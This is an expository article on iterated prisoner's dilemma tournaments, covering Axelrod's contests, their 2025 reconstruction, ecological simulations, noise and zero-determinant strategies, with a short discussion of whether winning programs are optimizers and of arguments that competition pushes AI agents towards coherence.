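# Tournaments and simulated ecologies of competing artificial agents

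## How contests between programs work, and what would count as an optimizer

Since about 1980, researchers have run contests between computer programs under fixed rules. The programs compete for points, simulated money, space in a computer's memory or survival, and in many contests the successful ones multiply. Political scientists have used these contests to study cooperation, biologists to study evolution and economists to study markets. Much of the shared vocabulary comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who in the 1980s invited people to submit programs to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game.

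### The game

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows the other's choice. Axelrod-Python's *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*, part of the manual for an open-source library that runs these contests, gives the usual story of two prisoners and converts years in prison into points by subtracting them from five. The result is the standard scoring, with the row player's points first:

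| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Yet two defectors get only 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each. The game's definition also requires mutual cooperation to score higher than taking turns at exploitation, which it does here because players who alternate average only 2.5 points each per round.

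When a game is repeated, a player can make its move depend on what has happened so far. A strategy is a rule that gives a move for every possible history of play. Most of what follows uses three simple strategies. Always Cooperate and Always Defect ignore the history. Tit for Tat, which won both of Axelrod's tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* represents each of the three by its probabilities of cooperating in the first round, after the opponent cooperates, and after the opponent defects. Always Cooperate is (1, 1, 1), Tit for Tat is (1, 1, 0) and Always Defect is (0, 0, 0).

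### Four kinds of contest

The simplest contest is the round-robin tournament. Every strategy plays every other, and usually a copy of itself, and the organizer ranks them by average score. The opponents a strategy meets are called its field.

An ecological simulation starts from the same match results but repeats the contest over many generations. Strategies that score above average make up a larger share of the next generation, those that score below average make up a smaller share, and no new strategies appear. An evolutionary simulation also adds new variants, by random mutation or by rewriting the programs.

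The Moran process, described in the textbook chapter *Moran Process*, models selection in a small population of fixed size. Each individual gets a fitness, usually its score against the others. Each step copies one individual, chosen with probability proportional to fitness, and the copy replaces another, chosen uniformly at random. Without mutation, this continues until only one type is left.

### A worked example

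Suppose a population is split equally among Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and Always Defect, and every match lasts 10 rounds. Two strategies that both cooperate throughout earn 30 points each. Always Defect scores 50 against Always Cooperate, which scores 0. Against Tit for Tat, Always Defect scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14 points to Tit for Tat's 9.

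| Points earned by | against Always Cooperate | against Tit for Tat | against Always Defect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 30 | 9 | 23 |
| Always Defect | 50 | 14 | 10 | 24.7 |

As a round robin, the contest ends here and the defector has won.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a rule for how the population changes, in which a strategy's new share equals its old share times its score, divided by the population's average score. (The continuous version is called replicator dynamics.) In the first generation the average is 22.56, so Always Defect grows from 33.3% to 33.3 × 24.67 / 22.56 = 36.5%. Tit for Tat grows slightly and Always Cooperate shrinks. Every strategy then meets a different mix of opponents, so its average score has to be recalculated.

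| Generation | Share: Always Cooperate | Share: Tit for Tat | Share: Always Defect | Score: Always Cooperate | Score: Tit for Tat | Score: Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 20.00 | 23.00 | 24.67 |
| 2 | 29.6% | 34.0% | 36.5% | 19.06 | 22.34 | 23.18 |
| 3 | 26.0% | 35.0% | 39.0% | 18.31 | 21.81 | 21.80 |
| 5 | 20.0% | 38.7% | 41.3% | 17.62 | 21.33 | 19.55 |
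| 10 | 13.6% | 60.5% | 25.9% | 22.23 | 24.56 | 17.87 |
| 20 | 13.8% | 85.6% | 0.6% | 29.82 | 29.87 | 18.95 |

In the third generation, Tit for Tat's score passes the defector's by about a hundredth of a point, and it stays ahead. The defector falls behind because its success removes the players it exploits. At the start, 16.7 of its 24.7 points come from Always Cooperate, but by the fifth generation only 10 do. Its share of the population keeps rising until then, because it still scores above the population average for a while after Tit for Tat passes it, and then collapses.

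No strategy changed its behaviour during those 20 generations. Scores changed because the mix of strategies in the population changed. This is frequency dependence, in which a strategy's success depends on how common it and its rivals are. The encyclopedia article *Evolutionary Games* explains that if a trait's success did not depend on its frequency, selection would eventually settle on the best variant. When it does depend on frequency, a trait can spread until it has created conditions in which other variants do better.

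The outcome also depends on the starting mix. Without Tit for Tat, Always Defect would drive out Always Cooperate from any mixed start. With only Tit for Tat and Always Defect present, Tit for Tat scores higher if it makes up more than one seventeenth of the population, about 6%, and lower if it is rarer. So the population can end up at either strategy. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, find the same two stable outcomes in the usual three-strategy model, but caution that the researcher chose those strategies by hand. When they admitted every rule that looks only at the opponent's last move, cooperation still evolved, but somewhat less of it.

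### Chance and mutation

Luck affects the outcome of a Moran process, whereas the calculation above assumes a population so large that luck averages out. One Tit for Tat player among nine defectors, again with 10-round matches, at first earns less than they do, 81 points against 94, because it has nobody to cooperate with. The formula in *Moran Process* nevertheless gives it about a 17% chance of taking over the population, compared with 10% for a player with no advantage or disadvantage. Selection therefore favours Tit for Tat here, although it still dies out about five times in six.

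One run of such a process is weak evidence about which strategy is best. In one sample run from *Moran Process*, another page of the Axelrod-Python manual, the population began with four different players and Always Defect won. In another, it began with three copies of each strategy in the worked example and one player that moved at random, and Always Cooperate won.

With mutation, the contest has no end point. Once the defectors have gone, Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate both score 30 in every match, so selection favors neither. In a finite population, the share of Always Cooperate can rise by chance, and a mutant defector can then exploit those unconditional cooperators. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, found that populations of these three strategies cycle from Always Defect to Tit for Tat to Always Cooperate and back. In such a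 contest, "the winner" can only mean the strategy that was most common over some period.

### Scoring well, computing and being coherent

Calling a winning strategy an "optimizer" is ambiguous, because the word can refer to several properties and a program may have one of them without the others.

A program may simply score well. That is a fact about the program and its field together, as the defector's rise and fall shows.

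An explicit optimizer is a program that uses a model of its situation to estimate the payoff of each option, then picks the best. In the prisoner's dilemma, it estimates how the opponent will respond to cooperation and to defection, adds up the points that would follow from each, and chooses the move with the higher total. A simple heuristic, by contrast, is a short fixed rule that uses few facts and doesn't compare payoffs.

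A program may instead be coherent, meaning that its choices across situations fit the maximization of one utility function under consistent beliefs. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. A standard example of incoherence is an agent that will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and another to swap the cherry for a banana. A trader can repeat these three swaps, collecting three cents each time and leaving the agent with the fruit it started with.

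Tit for Tat is a heuristic. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) print the surviving Fortran code in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. The function takes six inputs, including the turn number, both players' scores and a random number, but it ignores five of them and returns the opponent's previous move. The code contains no payoffs, so Tit for Tat would play the same way if the reward for exploiting a cooperator rose from 5 points to 500.

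Even so, Tit for Tat is often the best possible reply to its opponent. Suppose the opponent is also Tit for Tat, and another round always follows with probability *d*. Cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *d*). Defecting throughout earns 5 once and then 1 a round, which is no better if *d* is at least 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 and 0 in turn, for an expected total of 5/(1 − *d*²), which is no better if *d* is at least 2/3. At or above 2/3, no strategy beats steady cooperation, which is how Tit for Tat plays against itself. Tit for Tat is also a best reply to any opponent that never defects first and punishes defection heavily enough. An explicit optimizer with an accurate model of such opponents would calculate all this and make the same moves, so no one could tell the two apart from a record of the match.

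Tit for Tat does not get the highest possible score against every opponent. In a match known to last exactly 10 rounds, a player facing Tit for Tat scores 32 points by defecting only in the last round, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. Against Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat scores 30 points, while Always Defect would score 50. Against a player that moves at random, Tit for Tat averages 2.25 points a round in the long run, while Always Defect would average 3. An explicit optimizer could collect these extra points if it identified its opponent's strategy in time. If it guessed wrong and defected against a retaliator, it could lose far more than it stood to gain.

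Coherence is harder to define, because on a loose reading everything has it. Always Cooperate maximizes the opponent's points, Always Defect maximizes its own if it believes that nothing it does will affect the other player, and Tit for Tat maximizes the number of times it copies the opponent's previous move. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had made a similar objection, that even a creature twitching on the ground maximizes something if its utility function rewards exactly those twitches. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies that coherence concerns behaviour together with the preferences and beliefs that produce it. Her example is a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a dollar off for going only in the evenings. Someone might want precisely that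 series of deals. But if the assistant values only gym access and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards.

On this stricter reading, Tit for Tat contains nothing that works like a preference, so it is neither coherent nor incoherent. Grace allows that the arguments may not apply to such things. For programs that do have goals of some kind, the useful evidence is how they behave when the situation changes. A program that maximizes points should defect more when defection earns more points and cooperation brings nothing in return. It also should not throw away points in one match while giving something up to get them in another.

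### What to ask of a winner

Interest in this question has grown because some writers expect competition to push AI systems towards the coherent pursuit of goals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that competition may select for agents that fit the description of a maximizer even if nobody designed them that way. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that selection will turn companies run by AI into coherent agents, since the incoherent ones will fail. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) infers some pressure towards coherence but does not conclude that it is inevitable. Contests between programs are among the few settings where people can watch selection act on artificial agents and then examine how the winner works.

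Each contest raises three questions: what the winner computed, how much its success depended on the other entrants, and whether the agent, its designer or the selection process did the optimizing.

In the worked example, Tit for Tat computed nothing, and Always Defect could have taken over the population from a different starting mix. García and Traulsen call Tit for Tat's tournament success "highly environment dependent" for a related reason: it never outscores its opponent in a match, so it would have scored zero in a contest that counted matches won. The rule that adjusted the shares did the optimizing, since it was the only step in the simulation that compared one option's payoff with another's. A designer can also optimize beforehand, by calculating which rule should score highest against the expected field and submitting only that rule. The program may then be a few lines long, and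 its code will contain no trace of the calculation.

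## Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments and their 2025 reconstruction

### The first tournament

Axelrod wanted to find out how to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma well. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) explains that laboratory experiments gave little guidance because nearly all their subjects were new to the game. He therefore asked professional game theorists to write programs to play it. He received fourteen entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, and added a program called Random that cooperated half the time. Each program played every other program and a copy of itself. Every match lasted exactly 200 rounds, which the entrants knew in advance, and Axelrod ran the round robin five times to make the average scores more stable.

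Two programs that always cooperate earn 600 points each in a match of that length, and two that always defect earn 200 each. Tit for Tat won with an average of 504.5 points. Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, had submitted it. At four lines it was the shortest program, and the longest, at 77 lines, came last of the 14 entries. Axelrod had sent entrants a report on a preliminary tournament in which Tit for Tat came second. Many of them tried to improve on it, but none of their versions scored as well.

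Only the top eight programs avoided defecting first, at least until the last couple of rounds. Axelrod called such programs nice. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs earned about 600 points when they played one another, and there were enough of them to raise each other's averages.

The order of the top eight programs depended mostly on two lower-ranked programs, which Axelrod called kingmakers. The more important was Downing, which tried to calculate its most profitable reply to each opponent. Tit for Tat scored 597 points against Downing, while the third-placed program, by Rudy Nydegger, scored only 158. Averaged over 15 opponents, that difference comes to 29 points, more than the 19 points by which Nydegger's program trailed the winner.

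A different set of entries could easily have changed the result. To show people how to prepare an entry, Axelrod mailed out a sample program, Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. It would have won with an average score of 532, but nobody entered it. Look Ahead, which used a method from chess programs and had won the preliminary tournament, would also have beaten Tit for Tat, with 520.

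### Winning without outscoring anyone

Tit for Tat cannot finish a match ahead of its opponent. A player gains five points on the other when it defects while the other cooperates, and in every other round the two score the same. The gap between their totals is therefore five times the difference in how often they defected. Tit for Tat repeats each of its opponent's defections one round later, so the only one it can't repeat is a defection in the final round. It therefore ends every match either level or five points behind.

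Joss, a variant of Tit for Tat that also defects after 10% of its opponent's cooperative moves, beat Tit for Tat by 241 points to 236 in one match, but each program scored over 350 points less than it would have if both had cooperated throughout. Joss defected without provocation in the sixth round. Tit for Tat copied that defection, Joss copied Tit for Tat's, and the two took turns defecting until Joss made another random defection in round 25. From then on, both defected in every round.

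The tournament ranked programs by average points, so a high-scoring draw was worth more than a low-scoring win. The runner-up, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, beat James Graaskamp's entry 310 points to 305. Tit for Tat drew with Graaskamp's entry at 597 each.

### The second tournament

Axelrod sent his analysis of the first tournament to its entrants, invited them to enter a second, and advertised for new entrants in magazines for users of small computers. He received 62 entries from six countries, and the entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors. Adding Random brought the total to 63 strategies. To stop programs from exploiting a known last round, the rules gave every round a 0.346% chance of being the last. In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths at random beforehand (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds) and used the same five for every pair. Over an average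 match of 151 rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 453 points each.

The rules allowed anyone to submit Tit for Tat, but only Rapoport did. It won again, though narrowly, with 434.73 points to 433.88 for a program by Danny Champion and 431.77 for one by Otto Borufsen.

Some entrants to the second tournament had learned from Axelrod's report on the first that nice, forgiving programs do well, and 39 of the entries were nice. Others had concluded that such programs would be easy to exploit. David Gladstein's Tester defects in the first round to see whether its opponent retaliates. If the opponent ever defects, Tester cooperates once and plays Tit for Tat from then on. Otherwise, it soon settles into defecting every other round. Tit for Two Tats never punishes this, because Tester never defects twice in a row. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered Tit for Two Tats, which would have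 won the first tournament but came 24th in the second. Tester came 46th, because too many other programs retaliated.

Paul Harrington's entry, in eighth place, was the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice. It shows how elaborate Tit for Tat's rivals could be, with 112 program statements compared with Tit for Tat's five. According to Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second*, it mostly plays Tit for Tat for 36 rounds and then defects in round 37. After that it defects at random, with a probability that starts at 25% and rises slightly after each attempt, and it cooperates twice after each of these defections. It stops doing this if the opponent retaliates. Every 15 rounds, from round 30 onwards, it also runs a version of a chi-squared test to check whether the opponent is moving at random.

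### The ecological simulation

Axelrod then asked what would happen if people kept resubmitting the programs that did well and dropped those that did badly. To find out, he ran an ecological simulation using the same rule as in the worked example above. By the fifth generation, the 11 lowest-ranked programs had fallen to half their original numbers, and by the fiftieth, most of the bottom third had nearly disappeared.

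Harrington's program grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. Once those had gone, it could not compete with the nice ones, and it was extinct by generation 1,000. Tit for Tat started with a slight lead and never lost it. After 1,000 generations it was the most common program and still the fastest-growing.

In another check, Axelrod found that a program's scores against five of the others predicted its average against all 63 almost perfectly. He treated each of the five as representing a bloc within the field, and added a sixth bloc for whatever the five left unexplained. He then recalculated the results six times, each time making a different bloc five times as large. Tit for Tat won five of these hypothetical tournaments, and a program that had originally come 49th won the other.

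Axelrod took both exercises as evidence that Tit for Tat was robust. They show that its victory did not depend on the exact proportions of strategies in the field, but because both reuse match results from the same 63 programs, they don't show how it would have done against strategies that nobody had submitted in 1980.

### What Axelrod credited

Axelrod attributed Tit for Tat's success to its being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear, and he also advised players not to be envious or too clever. Knight and colleagues condense his explanation and advice into five properties: nice, provocable, forgiving, non-envious and simple.

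Niceness has the most evidence. It separated the top eight programs from the rest in the first tournament, and it correlated with score at 0.58 in the second. Being provocable means answering a defection with a defection. Tester exploited Tit for Two Tats because it was slow to do this. Being forgiving means returning to cooperation afterwards. In the first tournament, James Friedman's entry, which defected for the rest of the match once its opponent had defected, came seventh of the eight nice programs. Being non-envious means not trying to outscore the other player, and Tit for Tat could not outscore its opponent in any match.

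The case for simplicity is weaker. Tit for Tat was the shortest entry in both tournaments, but Axelrod found no relation in either between a program's length and its rank. He argued instead that an opponent trying to learn how Tit for Tat behaves will quickly discover that cooperation pays, while a very complicated rule can look random and so give its opponent no reason to cooperate. Simplicity helps in this way only against opponents that adapt during the match.

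### Rerunning the second tournament

Axelrod's published ranking comes from a single run, and many of the programs made random choices. For decades nobody could check how much luck affected the ranking, because the software that ran the tournament had been lost. The code for the 63 strategies was still available in one Fortran file on a University of Michigan website. Knight and colleagues made the few changes that a modern compiler needed, wrote software that let a current tournament program call the old functions round by round, and ran the whole contest 25,000 times with Axelrod's five match lengths.

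Dividing Axelrod's original scores by 151 makes them comparable with the new ones, which are averages per round.

| Program | Original rank | New rank | Original score per round | New score per round | Share of reruns won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 1 | 2.879 | 2.878 | 63% |
| Champion | 2 | 12 | 2.873 | 2.791 | 0% |
| Borufsen (k42r) | 3 | 2 | 2.859 | 2.861 | 31% |
| Harrington | 8 | 5 | 2.818 | 2.826 | 2% |

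Tit for Tat was the best program in this field on average, but it failed to win more than a third of the time. k42r, a program named after the label of its Fortran function, might well have won in 1980 if the random numbers had been different.

Most other programs stayed within three places of their original rank, but Tester rose ten places and Champion fell ten. Champion cooperates for ten rounds, plays Tit for Tat for the next fifteen, and after that defects only if the opponent has just defected, has cooperated less than 60% of the time, and has a cooperation rate below a random number between 0 and 1. Knight and colleagues found that the variable counting the opponent's cooperative moves did not reset to zero at the start of a match, a bug that could carry the count over from the previous match. A leftover count makes an opponent look more cooperative than it is, so Champion retaliates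 less often.

They corrected the bug before running the tournament, and the corrected program came 12th. That does not prove that the bug put Champion second in 1980. If Axelrod ran each match separately, the counter would have started at zero every time, and the surviving program may also differ from the one he used.

### How k42r works

Borufsen's program, k42r, has two states. In its normal state it plays much like Tit for Tat, but with extra rules for ending runs of mutual defection and the kind of alternating defections that ruined the match with Joss. Every 25 rounds it checks how often the opponent has cooperated. If the opponent seems to be moving at random, or defects most of the time, the program switches to its second state and defects.

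These additions address real weaknesses in Tit for Tat, which cannot end an exchange of retaliation by itself and is too generous to random players. Yet k42r's average score in the reruns was slightly lower than Tit for Tat's. Knight and colleagues suggest that its extra mechanisms were rarely needed, or brought little benefit, in such a cooperative field. They describe the program as sorting opponents into types and using a fixed response for each. It is a heuristic of 77 statements, not an explicit optimizer.

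### A field built for reciprocators

Cooperation made up 75% of all moves in the reruns, and only programs in the bottom 14% of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Knight and colleagues trace this to how Axelrod recruited his entrants, who had all read that Tit for Tat won the first tournament. Many wrote programs that resembled it or would cooperate well with similar programs. Entrants therefore did much of the optimizing before the second tournament began, by designing for the opponents they expected, and this benefited Tit for Tat even though nobody had redesigned it.

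To see how much the result depended on which strategies entered, Knight and colleagues took 209 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library that had not been in the original contest. They added each possible combination of one to four of them to the original 63, making 78.8 million hypothetical tournaments. They calculated the winner of each from the match scores of one large contest among all 272 strategies, with 250 repetitions at each match length.

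| Strategies added | Hypothetical tournaments | Won by Tit for Tat | Won by k42r | Won by an added strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

These percentages come from varying the field and averaging over 250 repetitions, which removes most of the luck. They therefore measure something different from the 63% in the reruns, which kept the field fixed and let luck vary. Knight and colleagues write that one extra entrant substantially increases Tit for Tat's chance of winning, but averaging alone would raise the figure, because Tit for Tat has the highest mean score in the original field. They don't explain why the figure rises between three additions and four.

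Added strategies almost never won, even though the library includes some very strong players. Four additions make up only 6% of a field of 67, so any strategy still earns nearly all its points against the programs of 1980, most of which reward reciprocity. In the full field of 272, however, no original entry finished higher than 16th. The hypothetical tournaments are therefore better evidence about Axelrod's field than about Tit for Tat. In their commentary on the work, Knight and colleagues describe that field as "particularly well-suited to Tit for Tat" and call generalizing from it a mistake.

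### Rebuilding the first tournament

The code of the first tournament is lost, so a rerun must rely on Axelrod's published descriptions. *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (2019), a post on Knight's blog Un peu de math, reports an attempt with new versions of all 15 programs and 500 repetitions. Tit for Tat came eighth, and an entry by the political scientist Bernard Grofman won. After the opening rounds, Grofman's program cooperates if both players made the same move last time and otherwise cooperates with probability 2/7.

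This is weak evidence that Axelrod's result was a fluke. He described some programs imprecisely, including Graaskamp's, the second of the two kingmakers. If its reconstruction behaves differently from the original, the order of the leading programs can change even when every other program is a perfect copy. The same eight nice programs still finished ahead of all the others. In the post's follow-up simulation, where each program's share of the population grew or shrank with its score, all eight coexisted and cooperation approached 100%.

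### Format, criterion and payoffs

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) accept the published scores but object more broadly to the rules of the contest. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, they argue that Tit for Tat's success depended on the tournament's format, its criterion of success and its payoff values, and that Axelrod justified none of these choices. (This Rapoport is Amnon, who co-wrote the entry that came sixth in the first tournament, Stein and Rapoport. Anatol Rapoport submitted Tit for Tat.) Knight and colleagues kept Axelrod's format, criterion and payoffs in their reruns, so the reconstruction does not directly address any of the three points.

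Rapoport and colleagues used the score table from the first tournament to calculate which programs would have won under a two-stage format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent the winner of each group to a final, and repeated the calculation for all 756,756 ways of forming the groups.

| Program | Reached the final | Won the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 41.4% | 30.0% |
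| Stein and Rapoport | 39.9% | 24.8% |
| Tit for Tat | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Nydegger | 41.5% | 10.2% |
| Grofman | 31.0% | 10.0% |

Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program, but won only about 26% of the finals it played. The kingmakers had usually been eliminated by then. About 85% of the finalists were nice programs, which cooperated with one another, so a final between three of them was decided by a few points.

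The score table shows where those points came from. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program and Stein and Rapoport's each scored 600 against Tit for Tat's 595, exactly the totals produced when one player defects in the last two of 200 rounds. When Rapoport and colleagues matched only the eight nice programs, Stein and Rapoport's came first and Tit for Tat tied for last, but by the scores in their table the two averaged 599.3 and 598.8 points, counting each program's match against a copy of itself. The reanalysis shows that the format could change the winner of the first tournament. It is weak evidence about the second, where nobody knew when the last round would come and so programs could not exploit it. The revived Fortran code would allow the same experiment on that tournament.

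Ranking the programs by matches won instead of points makes a larger difference. In the first tournament, Tit for Tat comes last with no wins, and Scott Feld's program, which came 11th on points, comes first with 12. Across all 15 programs, the two rankings have a correlation of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a noisy tournament of 223 programs in 2004, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points.

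Rapoport and colleagues point out that most sports rank competitors by wins, and that many of Axelrod's entrants seem to have written their programs to win matches. But the goal under the rules was to maximize points, and counting wins changes the game. As Axelrod notes in his book, players who care only about finishing ahead of each other are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. One player's gain is then always the other's loss, so cooperation has no benefit and Always Defect is the best strategy whatever the other player does. The objection is a sound warning against calling Tit for Tat the best strategy without saying what it is best at, but it does not show that Tit for Tat was bad at the task Axelrod set.

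Rapoport and colleagues' argument about payoffs is mostly conjecture. They suggest a game that pays 1 each for mutual cooperation and −1 each for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 200 and the cooperator gets −200. A single defection could wipe out Tit for Tat's earnings from a long match, so they doubt that Tit for Tat would still win, but they did not run that tournament. They cite 2011 simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners, and older experiments in which people's rate of cooperation ranged from 27% to 77% across seven versions of the game.

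By the previous section's calculation, steady cooperation is the best reply to Tit for Tat under the usual payoffs if the chance of another round is at least 2/3. With the payoffs that Rapoport and colleagues propose, that threshold rises to 199/201, or about 99%. The rules of the second tournament set the chance at 99.65%, so mutual cooperation between two copies of Tit for Tat would still have been stable, but only narrowly. Tit for Tat's average score would depend on how many opponents defected on it first, since it would lose 200 points each time instead of none.

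## Prisoner's dilemma contests after Tit for Tat: noise, extortion and trained strategies

### One flipped move

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments always made the moves they had chosen. Later researchers added noise, a small probability that a move is switched to its opposite. Tit for Tat performs badly under noise. Suppose two Tit for Tat players, A and B, are cooperating when A's move in round 5 flips to a defection.

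| Round | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cooperates | defects (flipped) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| B | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

Suppose two Tit for Tat players, A and B, are cooperating when an error turns one of A's moves into a defection. B copies the defection in the next round, A copies B's in the round after, and they keep taking turns defecting until another error flips a move. While they alternate, each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The next error is as likely to start a run of mutual defection as to restore cooperation. In a long enough match, however rare the errors are, the pair spends a quarter of the rounds cooperating together, a quarter defecting together and half alternating, for an average of 2.25 points each per round. Tit for Tat earns the same average against a player that moves at random.

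Generous Tit for Tat plays the same way except that it sometimes cooperates after a defection. Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* gives the probability as

*p* = min(1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*))

where *T* is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating with a defector. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so *p* is 1/3.

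Each term limits how forgiving a player can be before its opponent gains by defecting. An opponent that defects once gains 2 points. When it cooperates again in the next round, it loses 3 points if the player retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. On average, the opponent comes out ahead if *p* is above 1/3. An opponent that always defects averages 1 + 4*p* points a round, which is more than the 3 points from steady cooperation if *p* is above 1/2. Generous Tit for Tat forgives as often as both limits allow. When two such players meet, a flipped move leads to an average of three rounds of one-sided defection, including the flip itself, before cooperation resumes.

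In Win-Stay Lose-Shift, also known as Pavlov, a player's next move depends partly on its own last move. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the strategy as repeating a move after earning 5 or 3 points and switching after earning 1 or 0. Suppose A and B both use it and are cooperating when an error flips A's move to defection. A earns 5 and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation, two rounds after the error.

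This rule's weakness is that it keeps offering cooperation to a player that never returns it. Against Always Defect, every round counts as a loss, so Win-Stay Lose-Shift switches moves every time and averages half a point a round, while the defector averages 3. Two Win-Stay Lose-Shift players average at most 3 with each other, and errors lower their scores more than the defector's, so defectors can spread among them at these payoffs.

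### The 1980 field with noise

Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% chance that any move would flip. Cooperation fell from 75% of moves to 65%. Borufsen's k42r, which has rules for breaking up alternating defections, finished ahead of Tit for Tat but only in 10th place. The new winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, which was slightly less than the average program and less than Tit for Tat, which cooperated in 70%.

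An error rate of one move in a hundred was enough to move Tit for Tat out of the top ten. Knight and colleagues add that the test is not quite fair to the 1980 entrants, many of whom would probably have included more forgiveness or error correction if the rules had mentioned noise.

### Forcing a relation between the scores

A player who remembers only the previous round can control the relationship between the two players' scores in a long match, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson (2012) proved this in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* and called such strategies zero-determinant, after a determinant that equals zero in the proof.

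Press came across them by accident, when a program he had written to search for stable strategies with one round of memory kept crashing. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, he recounts that the crashes all lay on a single plane in the space of strategies. The program was built on the assumption that a player's strategy always affects the player's own score, which is false on that plane.

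Extort-2, an example of an extortionate strategy, consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In the table, "change" is calculated with cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and "surplus" means points above the 1 that each player gets for mutual defection.

| Previous round | Chance that Extort-2 cooperates next | Change from its last move | Its surplus minus twice the opponent's |
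|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 8/9 | −1/9 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Only Extort-2 cooperated | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 − 8 = −9 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 1/3 | +1/3 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long match the changes must average zero, because a rate of cooperation stays between 0 and 1 and cannot keep rising or falling. Each number in the last column is 18 times the change beside it, so that column averages zero too. Extort-2's average surplus is therefore exactly twice its opponent's, and the opponent cannot alter this relation, although it influences how often each row occurs.

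To build another zero-determinant strategy, a designer picks a different linear relation and chooses the four probabilities to match. Some relations are impossible because they would need probabilities below 0 or above 1. For example, a player can hold its opponent's average score at any value from 1 to 3 but cannot fix its own. Tit for Tat is the zero-determinant strategy that forces equal scores.

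Against a player that always cooperates, Extort-2 averages 3.5 points a round and the cooperator 2.25. Press and Dyson's example strategy, which takes three times the opponent's surplus, yields 3.73 and 1.91. The cooperator can't raise its score by defecting, because the two surpluses rise and fall together. An opponent that keeps adjusting its play to raise its own score therefore drifts towards full cooperation, which raises the extortioner's score even more. Press and Dyson simulated many such opponents against a strategy that takes five times the surplus, and all of them ended up giving it the maximum score, although there is no proof that this always happens.

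A more sophisticated opponent might refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' scores, in the hope that the extortioner will offer better terms. This can work only if the extortioner can change its strategy. Extort-2 cannot, because it consists of four fixed numbers that its designer worked out beforehand. It does not model its opponent, yet an opponent that optimizes during the match scores lower than it does.

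### Stewart and Plotkin's tournament

The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin put these strategies into a round robin of 19 programs in 2012. One entry, ZDGTFT-2, was a generous zero-determinant strategy. It always cooperates if the opponent has just cooperated. If the opponent has just defected, it cooperates with probability 1/8 if it cooperated in that round and 1/4 if it also defected. Over a long match, this forces its average score to fall short of 3 points a round by twice as much as its opponent's does, so it never finishes ahead.

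Axelrod-Python lists the results, some of which were:

| Strategy | Rank by average score | Rank by matches won |
|---|---|---|
| ZDGTFT-2 | 1 | 16 |
| Generous Tit for Tat | 2 | 18 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 7 | 13 |
| Extort-2 | 18 | 2 |

A match against Tit for Tat shows why the order reversed. Tit for Tat forces the two scores to be equal, while Extort-2 forces its own surplus to be double Tit for Tat's, so neither player can have a surplus and each averages 1 point a round. ZDGTFT-2 forces its own shortfall to be double Tit for Tat's, so by the same reasoning neither player has a shortfall and each averages 3.

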